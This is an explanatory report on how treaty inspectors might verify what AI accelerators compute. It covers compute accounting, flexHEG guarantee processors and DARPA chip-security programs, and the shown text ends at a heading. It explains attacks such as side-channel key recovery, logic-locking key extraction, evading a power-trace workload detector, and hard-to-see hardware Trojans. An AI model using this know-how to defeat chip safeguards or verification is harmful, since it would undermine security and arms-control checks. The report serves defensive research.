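# Government hardware-security research programs as a foundation for AI chip verification

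## What would a treaty inspector need from an AI chip?

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to run the arithmetic for artificial intelligence, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centers. Training a large model takes thousands of connected accelerators running for weeks or months, and only a handful of companies can make these chips. Several groups of researchers have therefore suggested that states could write AI agreements in terms of chips and computation, much as older treaties are based on warhead counts. AI chip verification refers to methods one state could use to check what another does with its accelerators under such an agreement.

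No agreement of this kind is in force, and much of the hardware needed to police one does not exist yet. But governments have funded many of the underlying technologies for two decades, and four government bodies matter most. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US Defense Department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the measurement standards and security guidelines that US agencies and many companies follow. The US Commerce Department, which includes NIST, runs chip export controls and oversees the research money in the CHIPS Act of 2022. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded high-risk research since 2023.

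### One claim about one cluster

Suppose a government claims that one of its data centers did not run a training job above the agreed size. Size means the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The government making the claim is the prover, and its rival is the verifier, which has to check the claim without trusting the prover.

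A verifier has to learn how the chips spent their time, as well as how many there are. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on a training job that achieves 40% of that speed. It would pass the limit of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Any large cluster could break the limit within weeks, so counting chips would not show whether one had.

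*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of bookkeeping for this, called compute accounting. The operator records every job. The verifier confirms entries, for example by re-running parts of the jobs in a data center both sides trust, and accepts the claim once the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. If the operator of the cluster above can account for 95% of its chip-hours, a secret job confined to the other 5% would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁵.

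An operator could falsify the register in several ways. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer who reports that 80% of a data center runs inference (the use of finished models) while the whole data center works on one training run. The developer might also present one long run as several unrelated short ones.

Ordinary inspection covers part of the problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish arms-control research center. The *Summary* (2026) of verification options from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California argues that inspectors could begin almost immediately to count chips in data centers, look for signs of tampering and set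 up cameras. But a camera only confirms that a chip is in its rack. Re-running a job gives far better evidence of what the chip computed, though it exposes code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a government may guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. The chip itself might supply evidence about its computations without that exposure.

Even a perfect security feature would not help an inspector with a chip that nobody has found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips,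 but may miss smaller ones.

### Six needs

An inspector who wants to rely on the chips in a state's declared clusters needs six things. Each one blocks a different way of cheating.

| Need | The cheating it blocks |
|---|---|
| Authentic identity | A few honest chips send in reports on behalf of many others |
| Known firmware | Altered low-level code produces false reports |
| Protection against physical tampering by the owner | The owner opens the device and copies its signing key or rewires its sensors |
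| A truthful record of computation | A banned training run appears in the register as inference |
| Secrecy for the owner's models | The verifier uses inspection to steal weights or code |
| A design the other side can inspect | The country that makes the chip hides a circuit in it for forging reports or spying |

An inspector can identify a chip by a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer puts into it. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The key is usually stored in the root of trust, a small component that the rest of the device's security depends on and that users must trust without further check. When the chip starts, the root of trust checks the manufacturer's signature on the first piece of firmware (the low-level code that operates the chip), and each piece then checks the next. An attacker who extracts the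 key can make another machine impersonate the chip, so the chip's provenance, its documented history from design to present owner, matters as much as the cryptography. The location checks that interest export-control officials depend on the same key.

A check inside the chip is not enough to convince someone outside it, so engineers use remote attestation, a signed report of the chip's identity and the firmware or software it is running. The verifier typically sends a fresh random number so that the party being checked cannot reuse an old report. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the loaded code, and signs it together with the number. The verifier then compares the hash with those of approved versions.

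Hardware that encrypts a customer's work while it runs and attests to the software is already sold under the name confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that using it across eight of Nvidia's B200 chips reduced speed by about 1–3% in well-configured inference and 10–13% in training. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system extends the encryption to a rack of 72 GPUs. So the loss of speed is no longer much of an objection. But Asad and Grunseid, who work for a vendor, measured only that loss and assumed the technology was secure. The attestation report they describe also covers the software present at launch and doesn't record what that software did over the following three months.

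Whether a chip is secure depends on the threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access they have and what needs protection. Cloud customers mostly worry about a data center's software and staff, while a treaty verifier worries about an owner with a laboratory, a government budget and years of unsupervised access to the chip. One common attack, the voltage glitch, briefly disturbs the power supply just as the chip checks a firmware signature, so that the chip accepts a false one. An attacker with more money can use a focused ion beam to cut into the chip and edit its circuits.

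Engineers have two kinds of defense against an owner who opens the device. Tamper-evident packaging keeps marks that an inspector can find later. Tamper-responsive packaging detects the attempt and erases the secrets or disables the chip. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for checking past use, but that a binding promise about future use needs a tamper response, because an owner who no longer cares about detection could otherwise break the seal and keep using the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also favors evidence over perfect resistance, on the model of the IAEA. A state laboratory can defeat one chip, but even a state could not plausibly defeat thousands one by one, and each attack may leave traces.

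A truthful record of a chip's computation is harder to get than its identity. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari considers these counters weak evidence because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Alternatively, a verifier can measure from outside the chip, using information that leaks through its power use, timing or emissions. Security engineers call these leaks side channels and normally try to close them.

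Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. Kimpson trained a detector only on the declared work, to flag anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. Running continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training inserted between stretches of inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

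The test used a single GPU, a small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. Its most useful result may be a way to defeat the detector, which sets its alarm threshold from recordings of declared work on the operator's own chip. Kimpson found that mixing 18 windows of training into 340 windows of those recordings completely hid one kind of training run. The detector still raised no alarms on honest work, so the verifier would have seen nothing wrong.

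Protecting the owner's secrets conflicts with these measurements. Nvidia's confidential mode turns off precise timers and performance profiling because they could leak protected data. Petrie and Aarne note that the version they examined also prevented other companies' devices from reading the accelerator's memory. A verifier might want all of these functions. The usual solution is to run the checks next to the chip and release only the conclusion. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a certificate that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the actual figure.

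An inspector also has to consider who made the chip. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits during design or manufacture. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on finished chips, because one insertion can spread through a whole production run. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to believe an attestation whose chain of signatures ends at an American company, and an American inspector would have the same problem with Chinese chips. In principle, the two sides could publish the design, pick chips at random, scan them and compare the scans with the design. However, Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with the published design code as an open research problem. Leading accelerators also have tens of billions of transistors and their designs are trade secrets, so it is attractive to put the trusted functions into a much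 smaller component.

### The flexHEG design

The fullest attempt to meet all six needs is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a concept from the researcher David Dalrymple. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it in a three-part 2025 series commissioned by ARIA. Nobody has built the full system. In the third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that the idea's most distinctive advantages are in dealings between states. The Washington think tank IFP, which has called for a public program to build such hardware, argues that purely cryptographic proofs still require far too much computation for AI workloads.

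The central component is a guarantee processor, a small secure processor beside the accelerator that checks and signs claims about how the accelerator is used. It would be open-source, so that each side's engineers could study it and compare random samples with the published design. A more cautious version runs the same instructions on processors from different manufacturers and compares the answers, so that a Trojan in one of them can be detected when the answers differ. The guarantee processor can be slower than the accelerator. In the version Petrie and Aarne favor for long-term research, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random portion of the results. They want it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to double-check one of that chip's 192 computing blocks.

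A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. One design embeds a fine conducting mesh in the wall and measures its resistance or capacitance, which change if anyone drills through. Such a change could trigger a charged capacitor that burns out the accelerator. Heat makes the enclosure harder to design. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the barrier must either be thin enough to sit between the chip and its cooler or let air or liquid through while keeping tools out. Designers could instead enclose a whole rack, which takes less custom engineering, but racks need repairs, and one successful break-in would expose many accelerators.

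Small tamper-responsive devices have been on sale for years. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products from IBM and Private Machines were certified at the highest level of FIPS 140, the US government's security standard for cryptographic hardware. None was publicly known to have been broken, although an older IBM device was. Petrie and Aarne still think a nation-state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, and they cannot estimate what each break would cost.

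The guarantee processor also needs trustworthy information about what the accelerator is doing. The strongest arrangement puts a component called an interlock on the accelerator's data path, so that all data and instructions pass through it and the accelerator can remain a black box. The interlock has to keep up with that traffic, which limits where it can go. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory and 900 gigabytes a second with neighboring GPUs, but only about 128 gigabytes a second on the route to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne therefore see the network card as the most promising place for outsiders to start. An interlock there can monitor traffic between machines directly, but it has to read the accelerator's memory through other components, and a skilled attacker may be able to fake those readings.

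Their method for counting operations across a cluster shows how the parts would work together:

1. The operator turns every accelerator off and on again, to clear stored data. Each interlock then creates a new session number with a count of zero.
2. As its accelerator works, the interlock raises that count. It also keeps a table with one row for each other device whose work has fed into the local data.
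3. Whenever data leaves, the table travels in front of it.
4. The receiving interlock adds any rows it lacks. Where it already has a row, it keeps the larger number.

The sum of the rows is the amount of computing that could have contributed to a result. A single running total could count the same operations twice. Suppose device A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to device B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With one total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a separate row for each device, A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct 3,000. A table for a million devices would take about 30 megabytes.

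An operator could still cheat by copying a partly trained model out of the cluster and bringing it back as "data" for a new job, whose compute count starts from zero. To counter this, the interlock could require an auditor's certificate for incoming data, or proof that the data is at least several months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per job and a three-month wait, an operator would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

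The design includes a secure update process because rules and software will change. The processor computes a hash of the proposed firmware, counts valid signatures from different members of a fixed list, and installs the update only if at least *k* of the *n* members have signed. If the members are states, no single government could loosen the rules or impose new ones. For verification alone, the owner can install updates voluntarily, since each certificate records the firmware version that produced it. Enforcing a new rule requires a further mechanism, such as a processor that blocks the accelerator unless it receives an update every three months. Whoever controls the signatures could then disable another country's accelerators by withholding updates, and Petrie and colleagues concede that states might see fully automatic compliance checks as a violation of their sovereignty.

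### How ready the pieces are

Engineers often grade maturity by technology readiness level (TRL), a scale from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in operation. Ansari graded 20 proposed mechanisms on a simplified version of this scale, then identified six as the core of what a multilateral treaty would need.

| Core mechanism for a treaty | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now (TRL 7–9) |
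| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Partly deployable now, otherwise near-term (TRL 4–6) |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research (TRL 2–3) |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Needs research (TRL 2–3) |
| FlexHEG-based claims | Needs research (TRL 2–3) |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Needs research (TRL 2–3) |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. The table supports this, although the two more mature entries require nothing from the accelerator. The ratings come from one author's reading of public literature, and two of the supporting points have become outdated since April 2026. Ansari wrote that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs, which it now does, and that no study had measured false alarms in detecting training from power use, which Kimpson has since done on one GPU.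 Neither advance changes the ratings of the four research-stage entries. Ansari found that nobody had fabricated a flexHEG or an embedded off-switch, let alone attacked one in a laboratory.

Estimates of the time needed differ mainly in whether they assume new accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in features would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips from leading AI work after the manufacturer starts. Additions to existing machines could come sooner. Petrie and Aarne suggest two to four years if integration goes smoothly, after an effort costing $10 million to $100 million. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be designed and tested in under two years.

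Other researchers are less troubled by the gap. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances, some of them on existing hardware. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that rival states could quickly add to their existing data centers. Scher and Thiergart observe that access can often substitute for technology, which explains much of the disagreement. A state that admits inspectors, cameras and sensors needs less from its chips, so the missing hardware matters most for rivals who would refuse such access. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both the chip features and the external monitors until research on them advances much further. They name DARPA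 as a possible funder and a NIST contest as one way to have outsiders attack the designs.

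## What did DARPA learn about the cost of building security into chips?

A guarantee processor would be a secure chip, and secure chips take longer to design than ordinary ones. DARPA aimed to reduce that design time with a program called Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS). It announced AISS in March 2019, chose two research teams in May 2020 and planned four years of work. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Seeks Secure Microchip Supply Chain* (2020) reports that a spokesperson gave the budget as $75 million.

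The program started from an estimate by its manager, Serge Leef, who had spent 28 years at the design-software company Mentor Graphics. He said in the announcement by DARPA (2019) that a modern chip could take six to nine months to design, and twice as long if it was to be secure. He gave no data, so the estimate is best read as an experienced engineer's rule of thumb. Leef said that large chip companies sold enough chips to pay for in-house security specialists, but mid-size companies and startups did not. Most chips were therefore largely unprotected, and adding defenses to a finished design is nearly impossible.

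Chip designers also have to trade security off against size, speed and power use. DARPA's spokesperson gave Breaking Defense the example of a sprinkler, which hardly needs the strongest protection, so a security block that fills much of its chip would not be justified. The program was meant to let a small team decide how much security to build in.

DARPA (2020) set a goal of getting from a chip's architecture to security-hardened RTL in one week instead of one year. RTL, or register-transfer level, is code that describes how data moves through a chip at each tick of its clock. Engineers still have to turn that code into a physical layout, then manufacture and test the chip. *Securing Chipset Design in DARPA's AISS Program* (Borza, 2020), a blog post for the design-software company Synopsys, described the goal as a finished "product" in one week, which is much more than DARPA aimed for.

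### Four kinds of attack

AISS addressed four classes of attack: side channels, reverse engineering, supply-chain attacks and malicious hardware. *NDIA Electronics Division Meeting with Serge Leef* (Leef, 2021), a slide deck for a defense-industry audience, pairs each class with a defense on the chip. The program assumed that the attacker had got past any safeguards outside the chip. A treaty inspector would have to assume the same, because the owner has physical possession of the chip.

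A side-channel attack can recover a chip's secret key by measuring the chip's power use while it encrypts data. *Quantifiable Assurance* (Ahmed, Bepary and colleagues, 2022) explains how this works against AES, a widely used encryption standard. The attacker records the power use for many known inputs, then guesses the key one byte at a time. For each of the 256 possible values of a byte, the attacker calculates what one bit inside the chip would have been in each recording and sorts the recordings into two groups by that bit. The two groups' power use differs clearly only if the guess is right. A 16-byte key therefore takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while trying every possible key would take up to 2¹²⁸.

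The AISS defense was to reduce these emissions. Designers can also hide them in noise from other circuits. The number of recordings an attacker needs is proportional to 1/(SNR × ρ²), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and ρ is the correlation between the attacker's model of the power use and the real signal. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio only doubles the number of recordings, which is a modest obstacle for an owner who can record the chip for years.

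Reverse engineers recover a chip's design from the chip itself. *S4oC* (2020) describes how they can start from the layout, reconstruct the transistors and work back to the logic gates. The main AISS defense was logic locking, in which designers add gates that make the chip produce wrong outputs unless it receives the correct secret key.

Ahmed and colleagues describe how attackers recover such keys. The attacker needs the locked design and a working chip. Software finds an input for which at least two possible keys would produce different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the working chip, and the software discards every key that would have produced a different output. Repeating this can reveal the key within a few hours, even when there are very many possible keys. Designers can't solve the problem by making wrong keys corrupt more of the chip's outputs, because each test then tends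 to eliminate more keys. Logic locking would also hinder inspectors, because it hides a design that rival states might want to publish and compare with the finished chips.

Supply-chain attackers sell used chips as new, relabel cheap chips as expensive ones, copy designs, or manufacture more chips than the customer ordered. The security engines in Leef's slides included a circuit that derives a fingerprint from tiny manufacturing differences and an "odometer" for detecting used chips. A database outside the chip, called the asset management infrastructure, would hold keys, certificates and tracking data. Northrop Grumman and IBM planned to develop it from DARPA's earlier work on chip authentication tags. In the process Leef described, a secure server records each chip's identity when the chip is first powered on during factory testing. The manufacturer then loads keys onto the chip, and authorized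 parties can later update its firmware and track its use.

To defend against hardware Trojans, AISS relied on monitoring the chip as it runs. A monitor on the internal connections can block a circuit from reading data it doesn't need. Engineers can also search a design for signals that almost never change, because a Trojan's author wants a trigger that ordinary tests won't set off. Neither method proves that a chip has no Trojans. Tests can show that a chip does everything in its specification, but Synopsys calls it "a much harder problem" to ensure that it does nothing else.

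The four classes leave out fault injection attacks, such as the voltage glitch. Leef's slides list a separate DARPA project, SCATE, for simulating these attacks. AISS also covered only on-chip structures, so it did not develop the tamper-responsive enclosures that a guarantee processor would need.

### How the design tools were meant to work

An AISS chip has one part that does its ordinary work and another, the security engine, that has its own memory and cryptographic circuits and serves as the root of trust. Leef showed three examples, based on processor designs from Arm and Synopsys and on the open RISC-V standard. According to DARPA, most chips at the time had no security engine because it was too complex to design and too expensive to integrate.

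The tools would choose and connect the parts in roughly these steps:

1. The designer picks a platform, such as automotive control, and sets targets for power, area, speed and security.
2. The software assembles candidate designs from existing circuit blocks. It includes a security engine and adjusts the engine's features to the targets. There can be billions of combinations.
3. It estimates the size, speed, power use and security of the candidates, and searches for the best overall score.
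4. The designer compares the best candidates and selects one.
5. The software generates the RTL with the blocks already connected, and other design tools turn it into a physical layout.

Leef's example was a controller for a car's power doors and windows. He gave it a 9 for size, 3 for power, 3 for security and 2 for performance. Within security, he put supply-chain attacks at 7, reverse engineering at 5, side channels at 2 and malicious hardware at 1. These numbers appear to be weights, in which case the designer mostly wants a small chip that is hard to counterfeit. For an accelerator under a treaty, side channels and malicious hardware would have to rank highest.

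The third step was the weak point. Existing tools could estimate size and performance well, but more than a year after the teams began work, Leef wrote that fast estimates of power and security still had to be developed.

Synopsys led the work on the automated design flow. Its team included Arm, Boeing, the chip-monitoring company UltraSoC, the University of Florida, Texas A&M University and the University of California, San Diego. According to Synopsys (2020), Boeing contributed a reference chip platform and its experience designing whole systems. Goodenough's *Arm Research Selected for DARPA Secure Silicon Program* lists Arm's tasks as an extensible reference platform, a flow for verifying and implementing designs, and a system for managing devices with attestation.

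Northrop Grumman worked with IBM, the University of Arkansas and the University of Florida. The two lead companies, Synopsys and Northrop Grumman, planned to develop Arm-based designs with different security engines, partly to show that the tools could accept engines from elsewhere, including specialized ones for the Defense Department. They also agreed that Synopsys would supply tools and circuit blocks to Northrop Grumman, which would supply the asset management infrastructure.

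### What came out of the program

DARPA's spokesperson hoped that many AISS features would appear in commercial design software before the program's expected end in 2024. Public sources appear to contain no final report, no test-chip measurements and no figures for how much the security features affected chip area, power or speed. They also don't seem to show that any team got from architecture to RTL in a week, or that a particular commercial tool came out of the program. DARPA's program page, *AISS*, still described only goals in January 2026. Results may exist in later budget documents or in restricted reports to the Defense Department.

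The companies were planning further ahead than DARPA. Borza wrote that the program was helping to determine what security in Synopsys products would look like in "five to 15 years", or between 2025 and 2035. Goodenough hoped to use the results in two Arm security product lines, Corstone and CryptoIsland.

A direct successor is also hard to identify. *Electronics Technology*, a summary of DARPA's fiscal 2026 electronics research budget by the data company HigherGov, lists more than 40 programs but not AISS. This is weak evidence, since the summary may be incomplete.

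Some recent figures come from outside the program. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) puts the cost of developing one security-hardened processor chiplet (a small chip that manufacturers combine with others in one package) at $7.8 million over three years. Idaho Scientific leads that project, which has no stated link to AISS. *SALSy* (2023) describes making chip layouts more secure in a 65-nanometer process, several generations older than those used for current accelerators. The changes reduced the area exposed to attack by 43% in one test circuit and 18.5% in another, but raised estimated power use in every design.

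The main figure DARPA has published on the cost of building security into chips, a doubling of design time, is an estimate from the start of the program. DARPA may have learned a good deal about the cost since then.

### Why security has no single score

An automatic search needs a number to optimize. Engineers measure area in square millimeters and power in watts, but security has no comparable unit. Ahmed and colleagues point out that calling a chip "x% secure" doesn't tell anyone which attacks it can resist, and new attacks keep appearing. Most of these researchers worked at the University of Florida or Synopsys, which both took part in AISS, so their work is a useful guide to the problem the program faced, though they don't present it as an AISS result.

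Researchers measure each threat differently. A common measure for side channels is the number of power recordings an attacker needs to find the key, while the measure for logic locking can be the computing time needed to recover the key. Neither measure can be converted into the other. *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification* (2023) notes that power side channels have some of the most effective metrics in hardware security, but that these do not apply to broader threats to a chip's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ahmed and colleagues knew of no metric for faults in the circuits that carry data.

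An average would also hide weak points. Suppose one design scores 9 out of 10 against three kinds of attack and 1 against a fourth, while another scores 7 against all four. Both average 7, but the first is much less secure because an attacker will choose the fourth kind of attack.

Defenses also affect each other. Ahmed and colleagues locked ten small test circuits and varied the compression circuits that manufacturers add to speed up chip testing. In one circuit of 212 gates, recovering the key took 1 second without compression and 17 seconds with 16-fold compression, though eightfold compression gave slightly less protection than fourfold. The compression circuits might also help a hardware Trojan leak secrets, so a chip's score for resisting key recovery could rise while its score for resisting Trojans fell. *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic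 Design Automation* (2022) adds that some security properties can't be modeled analytically.

A block's score can also change when designers put it into a larger chip. Ahmed and colleagues estimated how clearly an encryption circuit's electrical activity revealed which key it was using, on a scale where zero means no visible difference. Running six unrelated circuits at the same time lowered the figure from 0.31 to 0.12 for one version of the circuit, but only from 0.30 to 0.25 for another. They planned to convert such figures into a security score from 1 to 5, but described their estimates as very crude. More accurate analysis uses a more detailed description of the chip, and each added level of detail makes the analysis take about ten times as long.

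In its budget request for fiscal 2020, DARPA (2019) planned to "define security levels and metrics" as part of its chip-design research. NIST still listed similar work as a proposed activity in September 2025. Its program page *Hardware Security* proposes metrics for design-for-trust techniques, which make a design harder to copy, understand or alter. These techniques include logic locking, obfuscation, watermarking, metering (tracking each chip a factory makes) and split manufacturing (using different factories for different layers of a chip). NIST says some of them have no measure of how well they work. It plans to quantify their effectiveness, then publish the metrics and test whether the metrics are robust.

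NIST also wants better ways to estimate power leakage while a chip is being designed. Currently, engineers need millions of recordings from a manufactured chip to measure it accurately, and fixing a problem at that stage may mean making the chip again. A third proposal is a public collection of flawed and corrected chip designs, which would let researchers compare security tools on the same examples.

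### Which costs shrink on a large chip

As an illustration that does not use AISS measurements, suppose a security engine takes up 1 mm² of silicon. It would occupy 10% of a 10 mm² chip for a household device, but only about 0.12% of an 800 mm² accelerator. Manufacturing cost depends heavily on area, so an engine that is too expensive for the household device could add very little to the cost of the accelerator.

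This only works if the engine stays the same size. A block that stores a key and signs reports probably can stay the same size, but a guarantee processor needs more computing power as the accelerator gets faster. Petrie and Aarne want it to have 1/192 of the accelerator's computing power. If area increased in proportion to computing power, it would take up about 0.5% of the accelerator, or 4 mm², which is still small but four times as large as in the simple example.

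If security adds six to nine months to design time, as Leef's estimate implies, it delays a large chip as much as a small one, even though the security block takes up a smaller share of the large chip. The delay may matter more for an accelerator, since manufacturers release a new generation every year or two. The engineering cost is easier to absorb. If a security engine cost $7.8 million to develop, like the Defense Department's chiplet, that would add $78 to the cost of each of 100,000 accelerators, and leading accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

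Validation may cost more on a large chip. NIST says that checking whether a design works as intended accounts for over half the cost of a new chip. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) cites industry figures that put verification at up to 80% of design effort, and reports that the share of chips working on the first manufacturing attempt is the lowest since 2004. Adding a security engine means checking every route by which the rest of the chip could reach the engine's secrets. The largest circuit that Ahmed and colleagues locked and attacked had 5,628 gates, a tiny fraction of the number in an accelerator. AI might reduce the work. *ATLAS* (2026), for example, uses it to turn descriptions of threats into precise rules that engineers can check a design against.

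How much a security engine slows a chip depends on where it is placed. An engine beside the main circuits that signs an occasional report would barely slow them down. An interlock on the data path could slow them down more, and each faster accelerator would need a faster interlock.

Key management costs depend on the number of chips and how long they stay in service. The manufacturer needs a protected facility for loading keys, and someone has to run the servers, keep the records and cancel stolen keys for as long as the chips are in use. In the system Ahmed and colleagues describe, the asset management infrastructure also unlocks chips after manufacture, which stops a factory from secretly selling extra ones. Under a treaty, rival states would have to agree on who could unlock the chips.

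### What carries over to accelerators

Two of the inspector's six needs, an authentic identity and known firmware, match what the AISS security engine was supposed to provide. Borza described a cryptographic identity permanently bound to each device, and Arm's share of the work included attestation. Better tools for finding side channels would also help protect signing keys and perhaps the owner's models. But AISS did not try to produce a truthful record of computation. Its monitors look for signs of an attack, and the published plans do not describe them counting operations or recognizing a training run.

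Makers of leading accelerators would probably gain the least from automated security design, since they can afford specialists and Nvidia already sells chips that attest to their firmware. But a team designing a separate guarantee processor would be much like the customers Leef had in mind, with a few engineers, modest production volumes and no large security department. It could also accept a larger or slower chip in exchange for better protection. If the AISS tools work with outside security engines, as DARPA planned, they could considerably shorten the design work. The team would first have to ask Synopsys or DARPA whether the tools ever became good enough to use.

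## Can a chip's origin be authenticated?

DARPA intended AISS for chips that engineers had not yet designed. But an inspector usually has a finished chip and needs to know whether it came from the company named on the package and whether the factory built the design it received.

US agencies have worked on both problems since the mid-2000s by comparing finished chips with their designs, putting tiny tags in chip packages, dividing production between factories, vetting the factories and trying to standardize the records that accompany a chip. They have published far more targets than results.

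### Comparing a chip with its design

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that foreign factories could insert malicious circuits into military chips. DARPA responded with a program called TRUST in Integrated Circuits. *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (Collins, 2008) lists the program's three tasks: checking designs before manufacture, finished chips from untrusted factories, and FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer configures after buying them.

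For the second task, contractors would strip a chip layer by layer, take images of each layer and compare them with the layout file the designer had sent to the factory. They might have nine or more layers to examine, with features of 90 nanometers or less, and only one chip to take apart. According to DARPA's *TRUST* page, the program looked for any change to the chip, so an inspector would not have to guess what an attacker wanted. But factories also make harmless changes, such as adding bits of metal so that a layer polishes evenly, and the comparison has to ignore those.

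*Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) gives the targets for the first year of DARPA's TRUST program. A team had 480 hours of human and machine time to examine a chip with 100,000 transistors. If the chip came from an untrusted factory, the team had to find 90% of the altered transistors and wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of the others. DARPA planned to increase the number of transistors and shorten the time in each later phase.

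A team could meet such targets on a small test by luck, so Wilt and colleagues calculated how large the test had to be for 90% confidence. Even if the team found every altered transistor, the chip had to contain at least 21 of them. The team could raise at most 87 false alarms, because 100 would be exactly 0.1% and leave no margin for chance.

That 0.1% applies to each transistor. At the same rate, an accelerator with 50 billion transistors would produce 50 million false alarms.

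Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per chip would cause trouble in a large inspection. If an inspector tested a million genuine chips and ten fakes, the test would flag about 1,000 of the genuine chips. If it also caught nine of the fakes, fewer than 1% of the flagged chips would be fake, so a treaty could not treat each flag as a violation. Checking the flagged chips with a second test that had the same error rate would leave about one false alarm, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Wilt and colleagues warn that the results of different techniques may be correlated, which can make a combination look more accurate than it is.

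DARPA has apparently not published the TRUST teams' detection rates. The best public measurement comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a paper that a German-led group, Puschner, Moos and colleagues, presented in 2023. Moos had designed four chips, so the group had both the chips and their design files. Nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files instead, at ten places per chip. The others then searched for differences between the chips and the files without knowing where he had made the changes.

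The four chips came from different process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology named in nanometers (smaller numbers are newer).

| Process node | Changes found | False alarms | Area examined | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours |

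In all three missed cases, Moos had swapped one logic cell (a small ready-made circuit) for another. The software wrongly flagged only 517 of 3.4 million cells, or about 0.015%, but every chip produced false alarms, so a person would have to check the images before declaring a chip genuine. The group examined only the lowest layers, so the test did not cover changes to the wiring above.

Dirt was part of the problem because a single speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometer chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. A clean room and a microscope made for imaging chips should improve the results.

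Even with cleaner images, some changes could go undetected. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalyzed the same images with a better method and detected every change. But they also found pairs of cells that do opposite things and look almost identical in the images, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it. These look-alikes were more common at smaller nodes. The researchers used them to design a backdoor that gives an attacker higher privileges on a small open-source processor, and this kind of imaging would not reveal it.

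More sensitive microscopy could separate some of the pairs, though imaging a whole chip this way would be expensive. Dorschel and colleagues suggest that designers of high-security chips avoid the look-alike cells, which should have little effect on the chip's area or speed. A treaty could require this of a guarantee processor.

TRUST assumed the inspector had the original design, which a rival state might refuse to hand over. DARPA's IRIS program dealt with chips that came with only limited specifications. According to DARPA's *IRIS* page, the program aimed to work out what a chip does without destroying it and to judge its reliability from a small number of samples. DARPA (2014) announced that the research institute SRI International had supplied a scanning optical microscope from the program to a Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana. There seems to be no public figure for how many altered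 chips the microscope catches.

### SHIELD, a tag the size of a dust speck

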